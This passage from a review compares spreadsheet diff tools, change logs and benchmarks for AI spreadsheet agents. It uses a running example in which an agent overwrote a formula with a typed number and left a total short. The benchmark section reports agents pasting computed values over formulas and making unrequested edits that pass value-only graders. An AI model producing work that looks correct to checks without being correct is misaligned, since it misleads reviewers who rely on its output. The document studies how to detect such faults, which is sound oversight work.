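| D8 | =R[-2]C*R[-1]C | D9 | =R[-2]C*R[-1]C |

The number typed into D4 is easy to see because it splits a rectangle. One number typed into the middle of a column of 10,000 copied formulas would still turn one rectangle into three.

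For a rectangle of cells without formulas, DiffXL can store a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rectangle's contents. If the checksum differs, something in the rectangle has changed, but the program has to open both files to find out what. A company can give an outside auditor lists containing these checksums without revealing its data.

DiffXL then assigns each change a risk level, which users can adjust. By default, moving a block or sorting a range is low risk, changing a header is medium, and replacing a formula with a number is high. The high rating is sensible because the typed 150 would otherwise look like a trivial edit to one cell. Coblenz and colleagues' results make the low rating for sorting harder to defend, at least when formulas refer to part of the sorted table.

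Hunt acknowledges that the levels are subjective and asks whether three low-risk changes together should count as low, medium or high risk. The paper reports no test of whether high-risk changes are more often errors. It also describes no step that adjusts ranges for inserted rows, so DiffXL would list the total as changed whether its range was right or wrong.

A similar grouping can help language models, which otherwise have to read a worksheet cell by cell. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes software that summarises each large range by its position, data type, R1C1 formula and a few values from its edges. Cheng tested it on 50 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the 27 tasks that required more detail than the summary gave, the model requested 77% fewer cells with the summary than without it. Without the summary, the model failed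 at least one of three attempts on 22 tasks. With it, the model succeeded on all three attempts in 16 of those tasks. The tasks involved single workbooks, so the gain for comparing versions is unknown, but two summaries would be much shorter than two full worksheets.

### Matching unique formulas

FormulaMatch, which Jansen and colleagues used on the Alliander workbooks, reduces each version to its unique formulas and then matches old formulas to new ones, without aligning rows.

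It measures similarity by the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The old and new R1C1 texts of the total have a distance of two, because a 4 becomes a 5 and a 1 becomes a 2. The distance helps to find pairs but does not show how serious a change is. Changing =RC[-2]*RC[-1] to =RC[-2]+RC[-1] gives a distance of only one but would reduce the first product's revenue from 80 to 18.

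Several formulas can be equally similar, so FormulaMatch also compares five other properties:

- the calculated result
- how deeply the formula's functions and operations are nested
- the length of the chain of calculations leading to it
- the number of cells that refer to it
- the number of cells it refers to

FormulaMatch pairs formulas using a method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised for assigning students to colleges. It provisionally assigns each new formula to the old formula it most resembles. If several new formulas are assigned to the same old one, it keeps the best match and tries each of the others with its next most similar old formula. A later candidate can replace an earlier one if it is a better match. The process ends when every new formula either has a match or has no candidates left to try. FormulaMatch counts unmatched new formulas as added and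 unmatched old formulas as deleted.

The result is stable, meaning no old and new formula match each other better than either matches its assigned partner. Stable pairs can still be wrong. Suppose the agent had also put a total of the units, =SUM(B2:B6), in B7. In R1C1 notation this is =SUM(R[-5]C:R[-1]C), which differs from the old revenue total by one character, while the new revenue total differs by two. On text alone, FormulaMatch would pair the old revenue total with the new units total and report the real revenue total as an addition.

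The other properties might prevent this, since the revenue total is 510 in both versions and the tax depends on it. Jansen and colleagues do not explain how much weight these properties have or report an error rate for the matching. They suggest combining FormulaMatch with a method that detects structural changes. Here, adjusting the references for the new row would make the old and new formulas for the revenue total identical.

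Reducing a workbook to unique formulas also hides the typed number in D4. The revenue formula had four copies before the edit (D2 to D5) and has four after it (D2, D3, D5 and D6), so FormulaMatch would report it as unchanged. A summary by unique formula is a good way to present a long list of changes, but the program also needs to check whether each cell that held a formula still does.

### One cause and several effects

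Comparing formulas doesn't show how an edit changed the results. In *DUET* (2026), one AI agent grades another's work. The grader is told to compare the output workbook with the input cell by cell, read both formulas and calculated values, and fail any formula that is right in form but gives wrong values.

However, a list of changed values mixes cells that somebody edited with cells that were recalculated as a result. Suppose somebody raises the units in B2 of the original workbook from 10 to 12.

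| Cell | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 (units, product 1) | 10 | 12 | Source change |
| D2 (revenue, product 1) | 80 | 96 | Downstream value |
| D6 (total) | 510 | 526 | Downstream value |
| D8 (tax) | 102 | 105.2 | Downstream value |

One source change has altered four numbers. To separate the source change from its effects, a program can recalculate both versions and check each cell whose value differs. A cell whose typed value or adjusted formula has changed contains a source change, while a cell with the same formula but a different result contains a downstream value.

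The program can then trace the effects through a record of dependencies like the one Excel uses for recalculation. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this record a formula graph. It links each cell or range to every formula that refers to it. By following the links backwards from the tax, the program can find everything that could have changed it.

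Finding all the cells that depend on a given cell can be slow in large workbooks. Tang and colleagues found that a single cell can have as many as 300,000 dependents, and that their basic search method took up to 49 seconds to find all of a cell's dependents. Their faster method, TACO, uses the regularity of copied formulas. It stores one rule, that each revenue cell in D2:D5 depends on the cell two columns to its left, instead of four separate links from B2:B5. TACO can search these rules without expanding them, and in the best case it was more than 600 times as fast as a commercial spreadsheet program.

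#### Several causes at once

When several inputs change together, their separate effects may not add up to the total change. If the units in B2 rise from 10 to 12 and the price in C2 rises from 8 to 9, revenue rises by 28, from 80 to 108. The change in units alone would add 16, and the change in price alone would add 10. The remaining 2 comes from the price increase of 1 on each of the two extra units, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the two causes. A program can calculate the separate effects by applying one change at a time to the old version, then show the remainder on its own line.

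#### Ranking the effects

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of downstream values, so a program has to choose which ones to show first. It could start with final results, the values that no other formula uses, and sort them by how much they changed. In the original example, the only final result is the tax. After the agent's edit, the new product's revenue in D6 is also a final result, because the total leaves it out. A reviewer who sees one product's revenue listed among the final results might well wonder why it is there.

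A serious weakness of ranking by size is that a harmful edit may have no effect yet. Restoring the formula in D4 wouldn't change any value, so the typed 150 would rank last. Testing both versions with different inputs would expose the edit, because a new price in C4 changes the total in the original workbook but not in the edited one. Such tests can miss a formula that responds only to certain values, such as one that applies a discount above 100 units.

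The formula graph shows both of the agent's faults without any test inputs. Before the edit, D4 depended on B4 and C4, but now no formula depends on either. No formula depends on the new D6 either, although the total includes the other four revenue cells. A missing dependency may be intentional, but it gives the reviewer a specific cell to check when the displayed totals look normal.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an early version of a spreadsheet agent that highlighted the cells it changed. Four said they couldn't tell from the values how the agent had calculated them, and two suggested showing formulas, references and dependencies from the start.

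### Where tracing fails

Tracing depends on the references written in formulas, but some formulas determine what they refer to only when they are calculated. The INDIRECT function, for example, turns text into a reference. Wyatt, in *Adjusting Formulas for Top-Added Rows*, recommends =SUM(INDIRECT("A2"):A15) for totals that should include rows inserted at the top. Excel doesn't adjust the text "A2", so the range always starts at A2, but a program that looks only for ordinary references will find A15 and miss the rest of the range. Wyatt's alternative, =SUM(OFFSET(A1,1,0):A15), refers to A1 but starts adding at A2. Both formulas keep rows inserted at the top in the total but make it harder to trace.

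A program can find some of these hidden links by changing an input and checking which results change. This finds only links that exist with the values tested, because INDIRECT may take its reference text from another cell, and changing that text can make it refer to a different place.

Excel recomputes volatile functions at every recalculation, so their results can change even when no formula or input has changed. Recalculating the same version twice will usually identify cells that depend on random numbers, and the comparison can then list them separately. Two recalculations on the same day will not identify a formula that uses today's date, because its result changes only when the date does.

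Macros, which are small programs stored in a workbook, can write values and formulas into cells. The values look like typed inputs, and no reference connects them to the data the macro used. Neither DiffXL's rectangles nor FormulaMatch handles macros. Cheng adds that functions such as FILTER and UNIQUE return tables whose size depends on the data, so a range that fits today may be too short after the next update. A reliable analysis would have to consider every state the workbook could reach, but a comparison of two files covers only one state of each.

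### Formulas that break a pattern

*ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) needs only one version of a spreadsheet. It relies on the observation that people usually arrange similar formulas in rectangles, so a formula that interrupts a rectangle may be wrong.

ExceLint first records the position of each formula's inputs relative to the formula. The formula in D2 refers to the cells two columns and one column to its left, so the offsets are (−2, 0) and (−1, 0). ExceLint adds these to get the formula's fingerprint, (−3, 0), which all correct revenue formulas share. The fingerprint also includes two numbers, omitted here, for references to other worksheets and the presence of constants.

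Fingerprints are quick to compare but lose some information. Formulas with different references occasionally have the same sum, although this affected only 0.33% of fingerprints in an average workbook. Fingerprints also leave out the operation, so =B2*C2 and =B2+C2 have the same one.

ExceLint then divides the worksheet into rectangles with uniform fingerprints and measures how irregular the layout is by its normalised entropy:

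η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of cells in rectangle i, and n is the number of cells. Suppose the five revenue cells all contain formulas, but the last one is =B6*C5 by mistake. Its fingerprint is (−3, −1), so the cells form two rectangles, one with four cells and one with a single cell. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.31. Correcting the formula leaves one rectangle with an entropy of zero.

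For each suspicious group of formulas, ExceLint considers changing its fingerprint to match a neighbouring rectangle. It scores each possible fix as

size of the neighbouring rectangle / (drop in entropy × distance between the fingerprints)

A high score means a small change would bring a few formulas into line with many others. Large drops in entropy lower the score because they usually come from rewriting a whole block of formulas, and a whole block is more likely to be a different calculation than a mistake. By default, users see only the highest-scoring suggestions, up to 5% of the worksheet.

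#### Test results

Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 workbooks that other researchers had used to evaluate a similar program, CUSTODES. They spent about 34 hours checking the workbooks by hand, using ExceLint's colour display, and found 397 errors.

| | ExceLint | CUSTODES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 89 | 52 |
| False warnings | 223 | 1,816 |
| Average precision per workbook | 64.1% | 20.3% |
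| Average recall per workbook | 62.1% | 61.2% |

The averages per workbook make ExceLint look better than it would to someone working through all its warnings. Of the 312 warnings, 29% were correct, and these covered fewer than a quarter of the 397 errors. The averages are higher partly because a workbook without warnings counts as 100% precision, and ExceLint gave no warnings in 33 of the 70 workbooks. The five worst workbooks also accounted for about 45% of ExceLint's mistakes, which count for less in an average per workbook than in the totals.

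The comparison with CUSTODES isn't quite fair either. Most CUSTODES warnings are about missing formulas, such as a typed number in a column of calculations. Barowy and colleagues generally did not count these as errors, because the numbers were rarely wrong. But a typed number like the one in D4 may be what someone checking an edit most needs to find.

ExceLint also found the ranges that were too short in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt spreadsheet. Because 16 formulas had the wrong range, it marked the four correct formulas next to them as suspicious. It highlighted both groups, so a reviewer could see which was wrong. If all 20 had been wrong in the same way, there would have been no difference between them to detect.

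#### Typed numbers and missed updates

ExceLint would not suggest a fix for either fault in the agent's edit. It only proposes changing formulas to match other formulas, so it would skip the number in D4, although its colour display would show that cell in a different colour from those above and below it in the revenue column. It compares totals only with neighbouring totals, and there are none next to D7.

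ExceLint could do better when two totals are side by side. MrExcel's *Problem With Two AutoSum* describes a user who inserts a row and fills in only one of two columns. When the user adds another row with numbers in both, Excel extends the range of one total but not the other. The two totals then have different fingerprints, so ExceLint could flag the mismatch.

Some breaks in a pattern are intentional. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial models built by AI agents, requires formulas to be identical across a row and asks agents to mark any necessary exception, for example with a colour or a comment. A reviewer can then tell a deliberate exception from a mistake, unless the agent has marked a mistake as deliberate.

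The benchmark also warns that misplaced dollar signs make copied formulas use the wrong data without an error message. If every revenue formula multiplied by $C$2 instead of its own row's price, the column would be uniform and ExceLint would find nothing. A comparison with the earlier version would show the change in one line, from =RC[-2]*RC[-1] to =RC[-2]*R2C3.

Running a pattern check on both versions would combine these strengths. The program could report only new irregularities, which should remove many false warnings, though it would also miss old errors. It could then include typed numbers, because it would flag only those that had replaced a formula. In the example, it would report only D4.

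## What comparison tools and change logs display

A change view compares two saved versions of a workbook, while a change log records edits as they happen. For D4 in the example workbook, a change view can show that the number 150 replaced the formula =B4*C4. A log can also show who or what made the edit, and when. If the agent had first typed 105 by mistake and then corrected it to 150, the log could list both edits, but a change view would show only the final number.

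A change view can compare any two versions, regardless of the program used to edit them, but a log lists only the edits that the program could record. Neither would list the short total in D7 as a changed formula, because nobody edited that formula.

### Spreadsheet Compare

Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare, which Dou and colleagues used on the Enron workbooks, produces a change view. It runs only on Windows and comes with the enterprise editions of Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*. Users can also start it from Excel through the Inquire add-in, which Microsoft's *Compare workbooks using Spreadsheet Inquire* describes.

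In Spreadsheet Compare, the user selects an older and a newer file and ticks the types of difference to look for, such as formulas, macros or cell formats. The tool then displays the two versions of each worksheet in side-by-side grids, with the older one on the left. It colours changed cells by type of change and lists the details below the grids.

Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare* gives the example of a workbook of quarterly results in which column F adds up the year to date. The older version has provisional fourth-quarter figures in column E and an error in F5, which adds only B5:D5 and so leaves out the fourth quarter. The newer version has the final figures and the corrected formula in F5, =SUM(B5:E5).

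Ten cells differ between the two versions. The four new figures in E2:E5 are green, the color for changed entered values. Five totals are blue-green because they changed only in response to the new figures. The total in F5 also changed, but mainly because of its corrected formula. All five totals in column F differ, so a reviewer who looked only at the numbers would have no reason to single out F5.

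The list of results can also mix important and unimportant changes. O'Beirne (2013), in *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire*, reproduces one for a staffing plan. It has 13 entries: an added column, two deleted rows, two changed formulas, one changed input, six changed results and a change to an internal name. This is one of the two changed formulas:

- Old: =ROUND($C$21/I19,-3)/4/1000
- New: =ROUND($C$19/I17/1000,0)/4

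The row numbers differ because of the two deleted rows. One formula rounds to the nearest thousand and then divides by 1,000, while the other divides first and then rounds to a whole number, so they always give the same answer. The one changed input, which rose from 350,000 to 400,000, is enough to explain all six new results. A reviewer has to work this out, because the list labels the entries only "Formula Changed", "Entered Value Changed" or "Calculated Value Changed".

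O'Beirne also found that Spreadsheet Compare left out formulas that Excel had adjusted automatically, unless the user ticked an option to include "system generated" changes. For example, when somebody deleted row 9, =SUM(E6:E9) became =SUM(E6:E8) and the comparison showed no difference. This keeps the list short, but a range that Excel expanded correctly and a range that should have expanded but didn't are both missing from the changed formulas. In the example workbook, a reviewer could tell the two cases apart only by the results, because a correct edit would have produced an entry for the total rising from 510 to 610.

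Small differences within a cell are easy to miss too. CMOS Shop Talk's *Is There a “Compare” for Excel?* (2021), an article for editors, notes that the list shows the old and new contents without marking which characters differ. It suggests copying both columns into Word to compare them. The correction to F5 changed a single letter, which is easy to see in =SUM(B5:E5) but would be harder to spot in a long formula. Wichita State University's training page *Excel* explains that Spreadsheet Compare, unlike Word, has no buttons for accepting or rejecting a change. The reviewer has to open the workbook and correct it by hand.

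### Show Changes in Excel

Excel's change log is a pane called Show Changes. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, it lists the most recent edits first, and each entry shows what changed, who changed it, where and when, and the cell's previous value. Users can limit the list to a worksheet, a range or one cell. Excel combines a bulk edit into a single entry, which users can open to see the individual changes. The log goes back 365 days, up from 60 when Bhat, a program manager on the Excel team, introduced the feature.

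Excel's Show Changes log covers edits to values and formulas, including inserting, deleting, moving and sorting cells. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, it leaves out changes to charts and formatting, hidden cells, filters, and operations on PivotTables, which are Excel's interactive summary tables.

Gaps in the log are a bigger problem than these omissions for someone checking formulas. The log may be empty after somebody edits the workbook in an older version of Excel, uses a feature that the log doesn't support, or uploads, copies or replaces the file. Users can also clear the log for everyone who works on the file. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* explains that Copilot can summarise the log, but the summary has the same gaps.

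An agent that edits a file with openpyxl and then uploads it may therefore leave no record of its edits. A change view would still work if somebody had kept the old file. If an agent works inside Excel through an add-in or program code, Show Changes may list each edit but not the previous values. The reviewer needs the previous content of D4, because 150 looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the cell used to contain a formula.

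Excel's separate version history keeps older copies of the workbook, which users can open when the log is empty or doesn't go back far enough.

### Version history in Google Sheets

Version history in Google Sheets combines features of a log and a change view. Users choose an earlier version from a list, see who edited it, and find the changed cells highlighted in the worksheet. They can also open the edit history of a single cell. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* warns that a cell's edit history may leave out added or deleted rows and columns, format changes, and changes made by formulas. If a new price raised the total in the example, the total's edit history might not include the increase.

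Google sometimes merges versions, so the state of a workbook just before an agent's edit may be lost. Users can prevent this by naming a version, with a limit of 15 named versions per spreadsheet. A file's owner can permanently delete its history.

In September 2025 Google changed how Sheets displays a version. Google's *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets* (2025) explains that Sheets now shows only the rows with changed cells by default, and users have to tick a box to see the others. This saves a lot of scrolling in a long worksheet, but it can hide a cell that should have changed but didn't. For the agent's edit, the condensed view would show the typed number in row 4 and the new product in row 6. The total in row 7 would be hidden unless Sheets counted its move down one row as a change. If it were hidden, a reviewer would lose the chance to see it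 directly below the new product and notice that it was too low.

### Ten tools tested in 2019

Meerkerk's thesis has the most systematic comparison of tools, covering ten products in the versions available in 2018 and 2019. Two were Excel add-ins, five were separate programs and three ran in a web browser. Most compared whole workbooks, two compared one worksheet at a time, and one compared only a single column.

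Meerkerk tested ten comparison tools on two versions of a small workbook. The first had three worksheets, 78 values and 12 formulas. The second contained edited cells, inserted rows and columns, a new worksheet, formatting changes and a moved block of cells. The table shows how many of the tools reported each type of change.

| Type of change | Full support | Limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Cell values | 7 | 3 |
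| Formulas | 6 | 0 |
| Number and text formats | 4 | 0 |
| Inserted rows and columns | 3 | 0 |
| Named cells and ranges | 3 | 0 |
| Macro code | 3 | 1 |
| Inserted worksheets | 2 | 0 |
| Cell comments | 2 | 0 |
| Moved cells | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rows and columns | 0 | 0 |
| Charts | 0 | 0 |

The figure for formulas overstates how well the tools reveal formula changes. Three of the six tools that compared formulas, including xlCompare and DiffEngineX, did not detect inserted rows or columns, so a single insertion could hide a changed formula among misaligned cells. The table records only whether a change appears in the output, not whether a reviewer would find it there.

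Meerkerk tested the tools on a large workbook of 10.7 megabytes, with 202 worksheets and 1.1 million cells, about 890,000 of which contained formulas. Only three tools finished. Synkronizer finished after Meerkerk turned off Excel's automatic recalculation. Spreadsheet Compare took more than ten minutes and then stopped responding. Excel Compare listed only inserted and deleted rows. Of the other seven, some crashed or ran indefinitely, and others could not accept a file that large or compare a whole workbook.

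CompareXL, Meerkerk's own program, later loaded and compared two versions of this workbook in 17 seconds. It found 3,593 changes and combined them into ten entries. The result shows that a comparison of this size was practical on a laptop in 2019, but it comes from the program's developer and does not measure how current versions of the other tools perform.

### Current tools and Git

Several products now try to separate what somebody edited from what changed as a result. Compare for Excel uses different colours for direct changes, made in the cell itself, and indirect changes, which result from an edit elsewhere. According to Workshare's *Change types in Compare for Excel*, a cell with both kinds gets the colour for direct changes, and users can turn off the highlighting for indirect ones. Under this rule, F5 in Microsoft's example would stand out from the other totals. However, Workshare's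 indirect changes include both formulas Excel has adjusted for a new row and results that have changed because of a new input. Turning off their highlighting therefore removes a distraction but also hides changes in downstream values.

The spreadsheet assistant Tracelight has a separate switch for computed changes, which shows how new inputs affect later results. Tracelight's *Compare Workbooks* describes an AI summary of what the changes mean for the model. PerfectXL advertises that its comparison tool traces differences to the user's actions. These descriptions come from the tools' makers, not from tests.

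Some tools let users choose how rows are matched. Ablebits' *Compare Two Sheets in Excel from A to Z* explains that users can choose key columns that identify each row, or compare cell by cell if both worksheets have the same layout.

People who keep workbooks in Git, which programmers use to store and compare versions of files, need an additional tool to see changes in cells. One such tool is xltrail, a web platform that was one of the ten tools in Meerkerk's test. Its maker, xlwings, says it shows who changed what and when in cells, worksheets and macro code.

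The same company's free Git extension, Git XL, is much more limited. xlwings said in a newsletter that Git XL compared and merged macro code but did not support worksheets or cells. xltrail's *Git XL* still describes the extension in terms of macro code, and when a software directory checked the project in August 2024, its code had last changed that January. A reviewer who relied on Git XL would see neither of the agent's faults.

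A Git program can also pass two versions of a workbook to a separate comparison tool. Syntevo's *External Diff* gives a short script that does this with Spreadsheet Compare. xlCompare connects to Git in a similar way and can compare three files at once, which is useful when two people have edited copies of the same original. In both cases, the reviewer sees the comparison tool's display of the versions Git supplies.

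### Forms of display

Five of the ten tools that Meerkerk tested displayed the two versions side by side. Chambers and colleagues, who developed SheetDiff, preferred to show the changes in context on one worksheet. According to Meerkerk, they argued that colouring two separate worksheets forces users to switch constantly between them and judge the differences from memory.

Comparing two worksheets probably strains memory most when formulas are long or matching rows are in different positions. The Operis Analysis Kit, a commercial auditing tool that O'Beirne compares with Inquire, inserts blank rows and columns to align the two worksheets. A display on one worksheet avoids switching between two, but it has to show both the old and new contents in the same cell and include deleted rows somewhere.

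The add-in XLTools marks changes on a single worksheet. XLTools' *Safely keep revision history, track and compare changes in Excel spreadsheets* describes a temporary workbook that highlights the changed cells, with an option to open two versions in Inquire for more detail. An early design for SheetGit, a version control system, would have replayed changes by moving the cursor through the worksheet, which Meerkerk considers impractical when there are many changes. *Get Your Spreadsheets Under (Version) Control* presents SheetGit more fully.

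A list takes up less space than a grid and can include the full text of each formula, but it separates a changed cell from its neighbours. A summary by worksheet is shorter still and helps a reviewer decide where to start. The table shows how the agent's two faults would appear in each display, assuming the program aligns the rows correctly and ignores automatic adjustments.

| Form of display | Typed number in D4 | Short total in D7 |
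|---|---|---|
| Two grids side by side | Highlighted in both | Visible, not highlighted |
| One worksheet with highlights | Highlighted | Visible, not highlighted |
| Changed rows only | Highlighted | Hidden |
| List of changes | Has an entry | Has no entry |
| Summary by worksheet | Adds one to the count | Adds nothing |

Displays that keep the whole worksheet visible therefore make missed updates easier to spot, at least in a small workbook. They reveal less about the change to D4. If the grid displays results, D4 shows 150 both before and after the edit, and only the highlight indicates that the cell was edited. The reviewer still needs the old formula to understand the change.

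### CompareXL's interviews and user tests

Before designing CompareXL's display, Meerkerk interviewed six spreadsheet users from a university, a small company, an investment company and an insurer. They wanted different things from a comparison. A finance manager at the university cared only about changed formulas, because most errors there arose in the calculations. An employee of the small company wanted a summary to send with each new version, because colleagues' emails often described changes incompletely or incorrectly. The software engineer at the investment company needed a report for auditors and a quick way to check that all formulas were unchanged.

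At the insurer, one manager wanted to know which edit had caused invalid references. Another had 20 colleagues working on the same budget workbook and wanted to check that each had changed only their own part. For that check, comparing each uploaded version with the one before it would be more dependable than using Excel's change log. The log names the person who made each edit, but it can be empty when people upload new versions of the file, as these colleagues did.

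CompareXL meets these needs by starting with an overview and letting users open more detail. The first screen is a small table that counts insertions, changes and deletions separately for data, formulas and structure. Another screen lists the worksheets of both versions, connects matching ones and marks those with changes. For a changed formula, the full list shows the common text once in black, with deleted characters in red and inserted ones in green. This solves the problem that CMOS Shop Talk found in Inquire.

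The counts on the first screen make it easy to check that nobody has changed a formula, but a count of zero can also mean that somebody forgot a necessary update, as the maker of Alliander's gas report did.

Six people tested the finished program, including three Meerkerk had interviewed. After a demonstration, they made their own edits and judged whether CompareXL reported them correctly. They then tried it on their own workbooks for 15 to 30 minutes and rated it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The average was 4.4, with a high of 4.8 for summarising large numbers of changes and a low of 3.7 for completeness. All six also wanted the program to compare cell protection, external data connections and pivot tables. One, an Excel expert, would not use it regularly until it covered more.

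The testers also wanted a visual display of the changes, which supports Chambers and colleagues' preference for showing them in context. They liked the overview and the marking of changes within formulas, but these opinions are weak evidence that the display would help people catch errors. Meerkerk acknowledges that six people are too few for statistical conclusions. The person who built the program also asked for the ratings, and nobody tried another tool under the same conditions.

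More importantly, Meerkerk did not measure how many changes or errors the testers noticed. In the first part of the test, the testers had made the edits themselves, so they knew what to look for. The owner of the example workbook, however, asked for a new product and has no reason to expect a change in D4.

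## Errors in AI edits and how current products show them

The owner of the example workbook would have more reason to check D4 if agents often made changes nobody requested. The main evidence on this comes from benchmarks, which give agents a fixed set of tasks and score the workbooks they return. The scores depend heavily on what each benchmark counts as correct. Some compare only the final values and would mark the 150 in D4 correct. Others change an input to test whether the results update, or check that the rest of the workbook is unchanged.

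### Short editing tasks

SpreadsheetBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks, has 912 tasks taken from online Excel help forums. According to Chi and colleagues, each task consists of a starting workbook, an instruction, a correct final workbook and a list of cell ranges. The agent passes if its workbook matches the correct one in those ranges.

Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025) ranked its own spreadsheet agent first with 59.25%, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel with 57.2%. Google has since reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets, and GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026) gives 73.46% for WPS AI in June 2026. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25% with Claude Sonnet 5, but on a verified set of 400 tasks, so the figure isn't directly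 comparable with scores on the full set of 912.

At this level of accuracy, the remaining failures are partly a matter of chance. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports 11 real mistakes by its agent, including a missing dollar sign in a formula and a script that made a destructive edit. When the company ran those 11 tasks ten more times, the agent succeeded at least half the time on seven of them. The agent can therefore do most of these tasks, but a reviewer can't rely on its past success, because it may get a request wrong today that it handled correctly last month.

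Matching values is also a weak test of a formula. If a benchmark compares only the final value, a typed 150 passes just as =B4*C4 does. A SpreadsheetBench task can include several starting workbooks, and if their data differ, a typed number that is right in one will be wrong in another. But the comparison covers only the listed ranges. If the example were a task that checked only D6:D9, the agent would fail because of the total and the tax. An agent that extended the total correctly would pass, whatever it had done to D4.

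### Larger workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) covers larger tasks, mostly in finance and accounting. Experts built complete workbooks from company reports and similar data, then removed parts or inserted errors for the agents to fix. The average task involves 11.8 worksheets and requires changes to about 594 cells.

The benchmark has two main scores. Modification is the share of those cells that end up with the right value. Accuracy is the share of workbooks in which every cell has the right value, including the cells the agent should have left alone.

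Adding the fifth product to the example workbook changes the contents of ten cells when they are compared by address: four in row 6 and two each in rows 7, 8 and 9. The agent got eight of them right, all but D7 and D9, so it would score 80% on modification and zero on accuracy. If it had also extended the total, it would score 100% on both, even with the 150 typed into D4. Checking every cell therefore catches an unrequested edit only if the edit changes a value.

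Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models tested:

| Type of task | Tasks | Modification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making charts | 24 | | 62.5% of criteria met |
| All | 321 | 77.2% | 34.9% |

The size of the tasks makes the gap between the two scores less surprising. A financial modelling task requires changing about 1,165 cells, so an agent that got 99% of them right would still get about a dozen wrong. The result is dated March 2026 on the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

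The tasks on finding errors matter most for review, because the agent isn't told where the errors are or what kind to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by wrong plus or minus signs, 57% of those affected by misplaced dollar signs in cell references, and 40% of those affected by numbers typed into formulas. With models of that generation, a second agent could not reliably check the first one's work.

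Newer models still have trouble reading workbooks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on questions about 70 workbooks and data files, with no editing required. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38.3% of attempts. One difficulty was choosing the right figure when a summary total left out a row, as D7 does.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* also examines why Claude Opus 4.6 failed. The two most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. In one task, it had to fill in missing parts of a bank's financial model. It wrote textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but the references pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were right. A reviewer who read such a formula without checking its references could easily approve it.

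Add-ins that work inside Excel did no better. On 30 of the harder tasks, Claude for Excel scored highest of four spreadsheet products, with 15.4%.

### Right values from wrong formulas

A wrong formula can produce the expected answer by coincidence. *MBABench* describes a task in which Claude had to add up four quarters of a company's results at a time. Claude's ranges were off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers were still right. In another task, a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as numbers.

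Comparing values alone would have missed both faults. An AI grader that also read the formulas caught them, and it agreed overall with 92% of 408 expert judgements. The range error resembles the fault in D7 and the pasted results resemble the one in D4, so such a grader might catch both faults in the example.

A simpler test is to count formulas. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) applies it to financial forecasts that agents build, where future figures should follow from assumptions. One model, Step-3.7-flash, typed the same goodwill figure, 15,000, into eight columns of a balance sheet and did the same with several other items. Only 233 of the 269 numbers (86.6%) in the forecast area came from formulas. Because this was below 90%, the benchmark capped the workbook's score at 50 and labeled the workbook "a scenario snapshot, not a model". It rejected ten other workbooks outright because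 they had too few formulas, including seven with none in the forecast.

A threshold like this works when an agent has typed in whole blocks of numbers, but it would miss a single overwritten formula in a large model. One typed number among 1,000 cells leaves the share of formulas at 99.9%.

### Changing an input and recalculating

A more direct way to find a number typed in place of a formula is to change a value it should depend on. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a benchmark of 131 finance tasks, 82 of which ask the agent to edit an existing workbook. In a typical check, the grader raises an interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, recalculates the workbook, and checks whether interest payments change to the expected figure.

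In the example, raising the price in C4 would reveal the typed number in D4, because the total would stay the same. Changing the price in C2 would not reveal it, because the first product's revenue doesn't pass through D4. Each check covers only the chain of formulas between one input and one result.

Kundurthy and colleagues tested five models on 75 editing tasks. The models met about 50% to 68% of the criteria for correct formulas, but only 15% to 37% of those that involved changing an input. Typed numbers explain only part of this gap. A result that is wrong before the input changes will usually be wrong afterwards too, and the models met only 20% to 48% of the criteria for results with the original inputs. Changing an input lowered each model's pass rate by a further 5 to 19 percentage points.

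Many of the wrong results came from formulas that did update when their inputs changed. The models added payments they should have subtracted, matched figures to the wrong quarter, or entered 5% as 5 instead of 0.05. They also differed in how often they recalculated the workbook, which an agent must do to check that a total has changed as it should. GPT-5.5 recalculated in every task, Claude Opus 4.7 in three quarters of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each in fewer than half.

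### Changes that nobody requested

A benchmark can measure unwanted edits only if it specifies what must stay the same. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) specifies this for 170 tasks with Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. An agent passes only if it makes every required change and leaves the protected content unchanged. The table shows the pass rates of three products in September 2026.

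| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy ones, with one file each | 86% | 58% | 84% |
| 70 of medium difficulty | 53% | 50% | 63% |
| 50 hard ones, with three linked files each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
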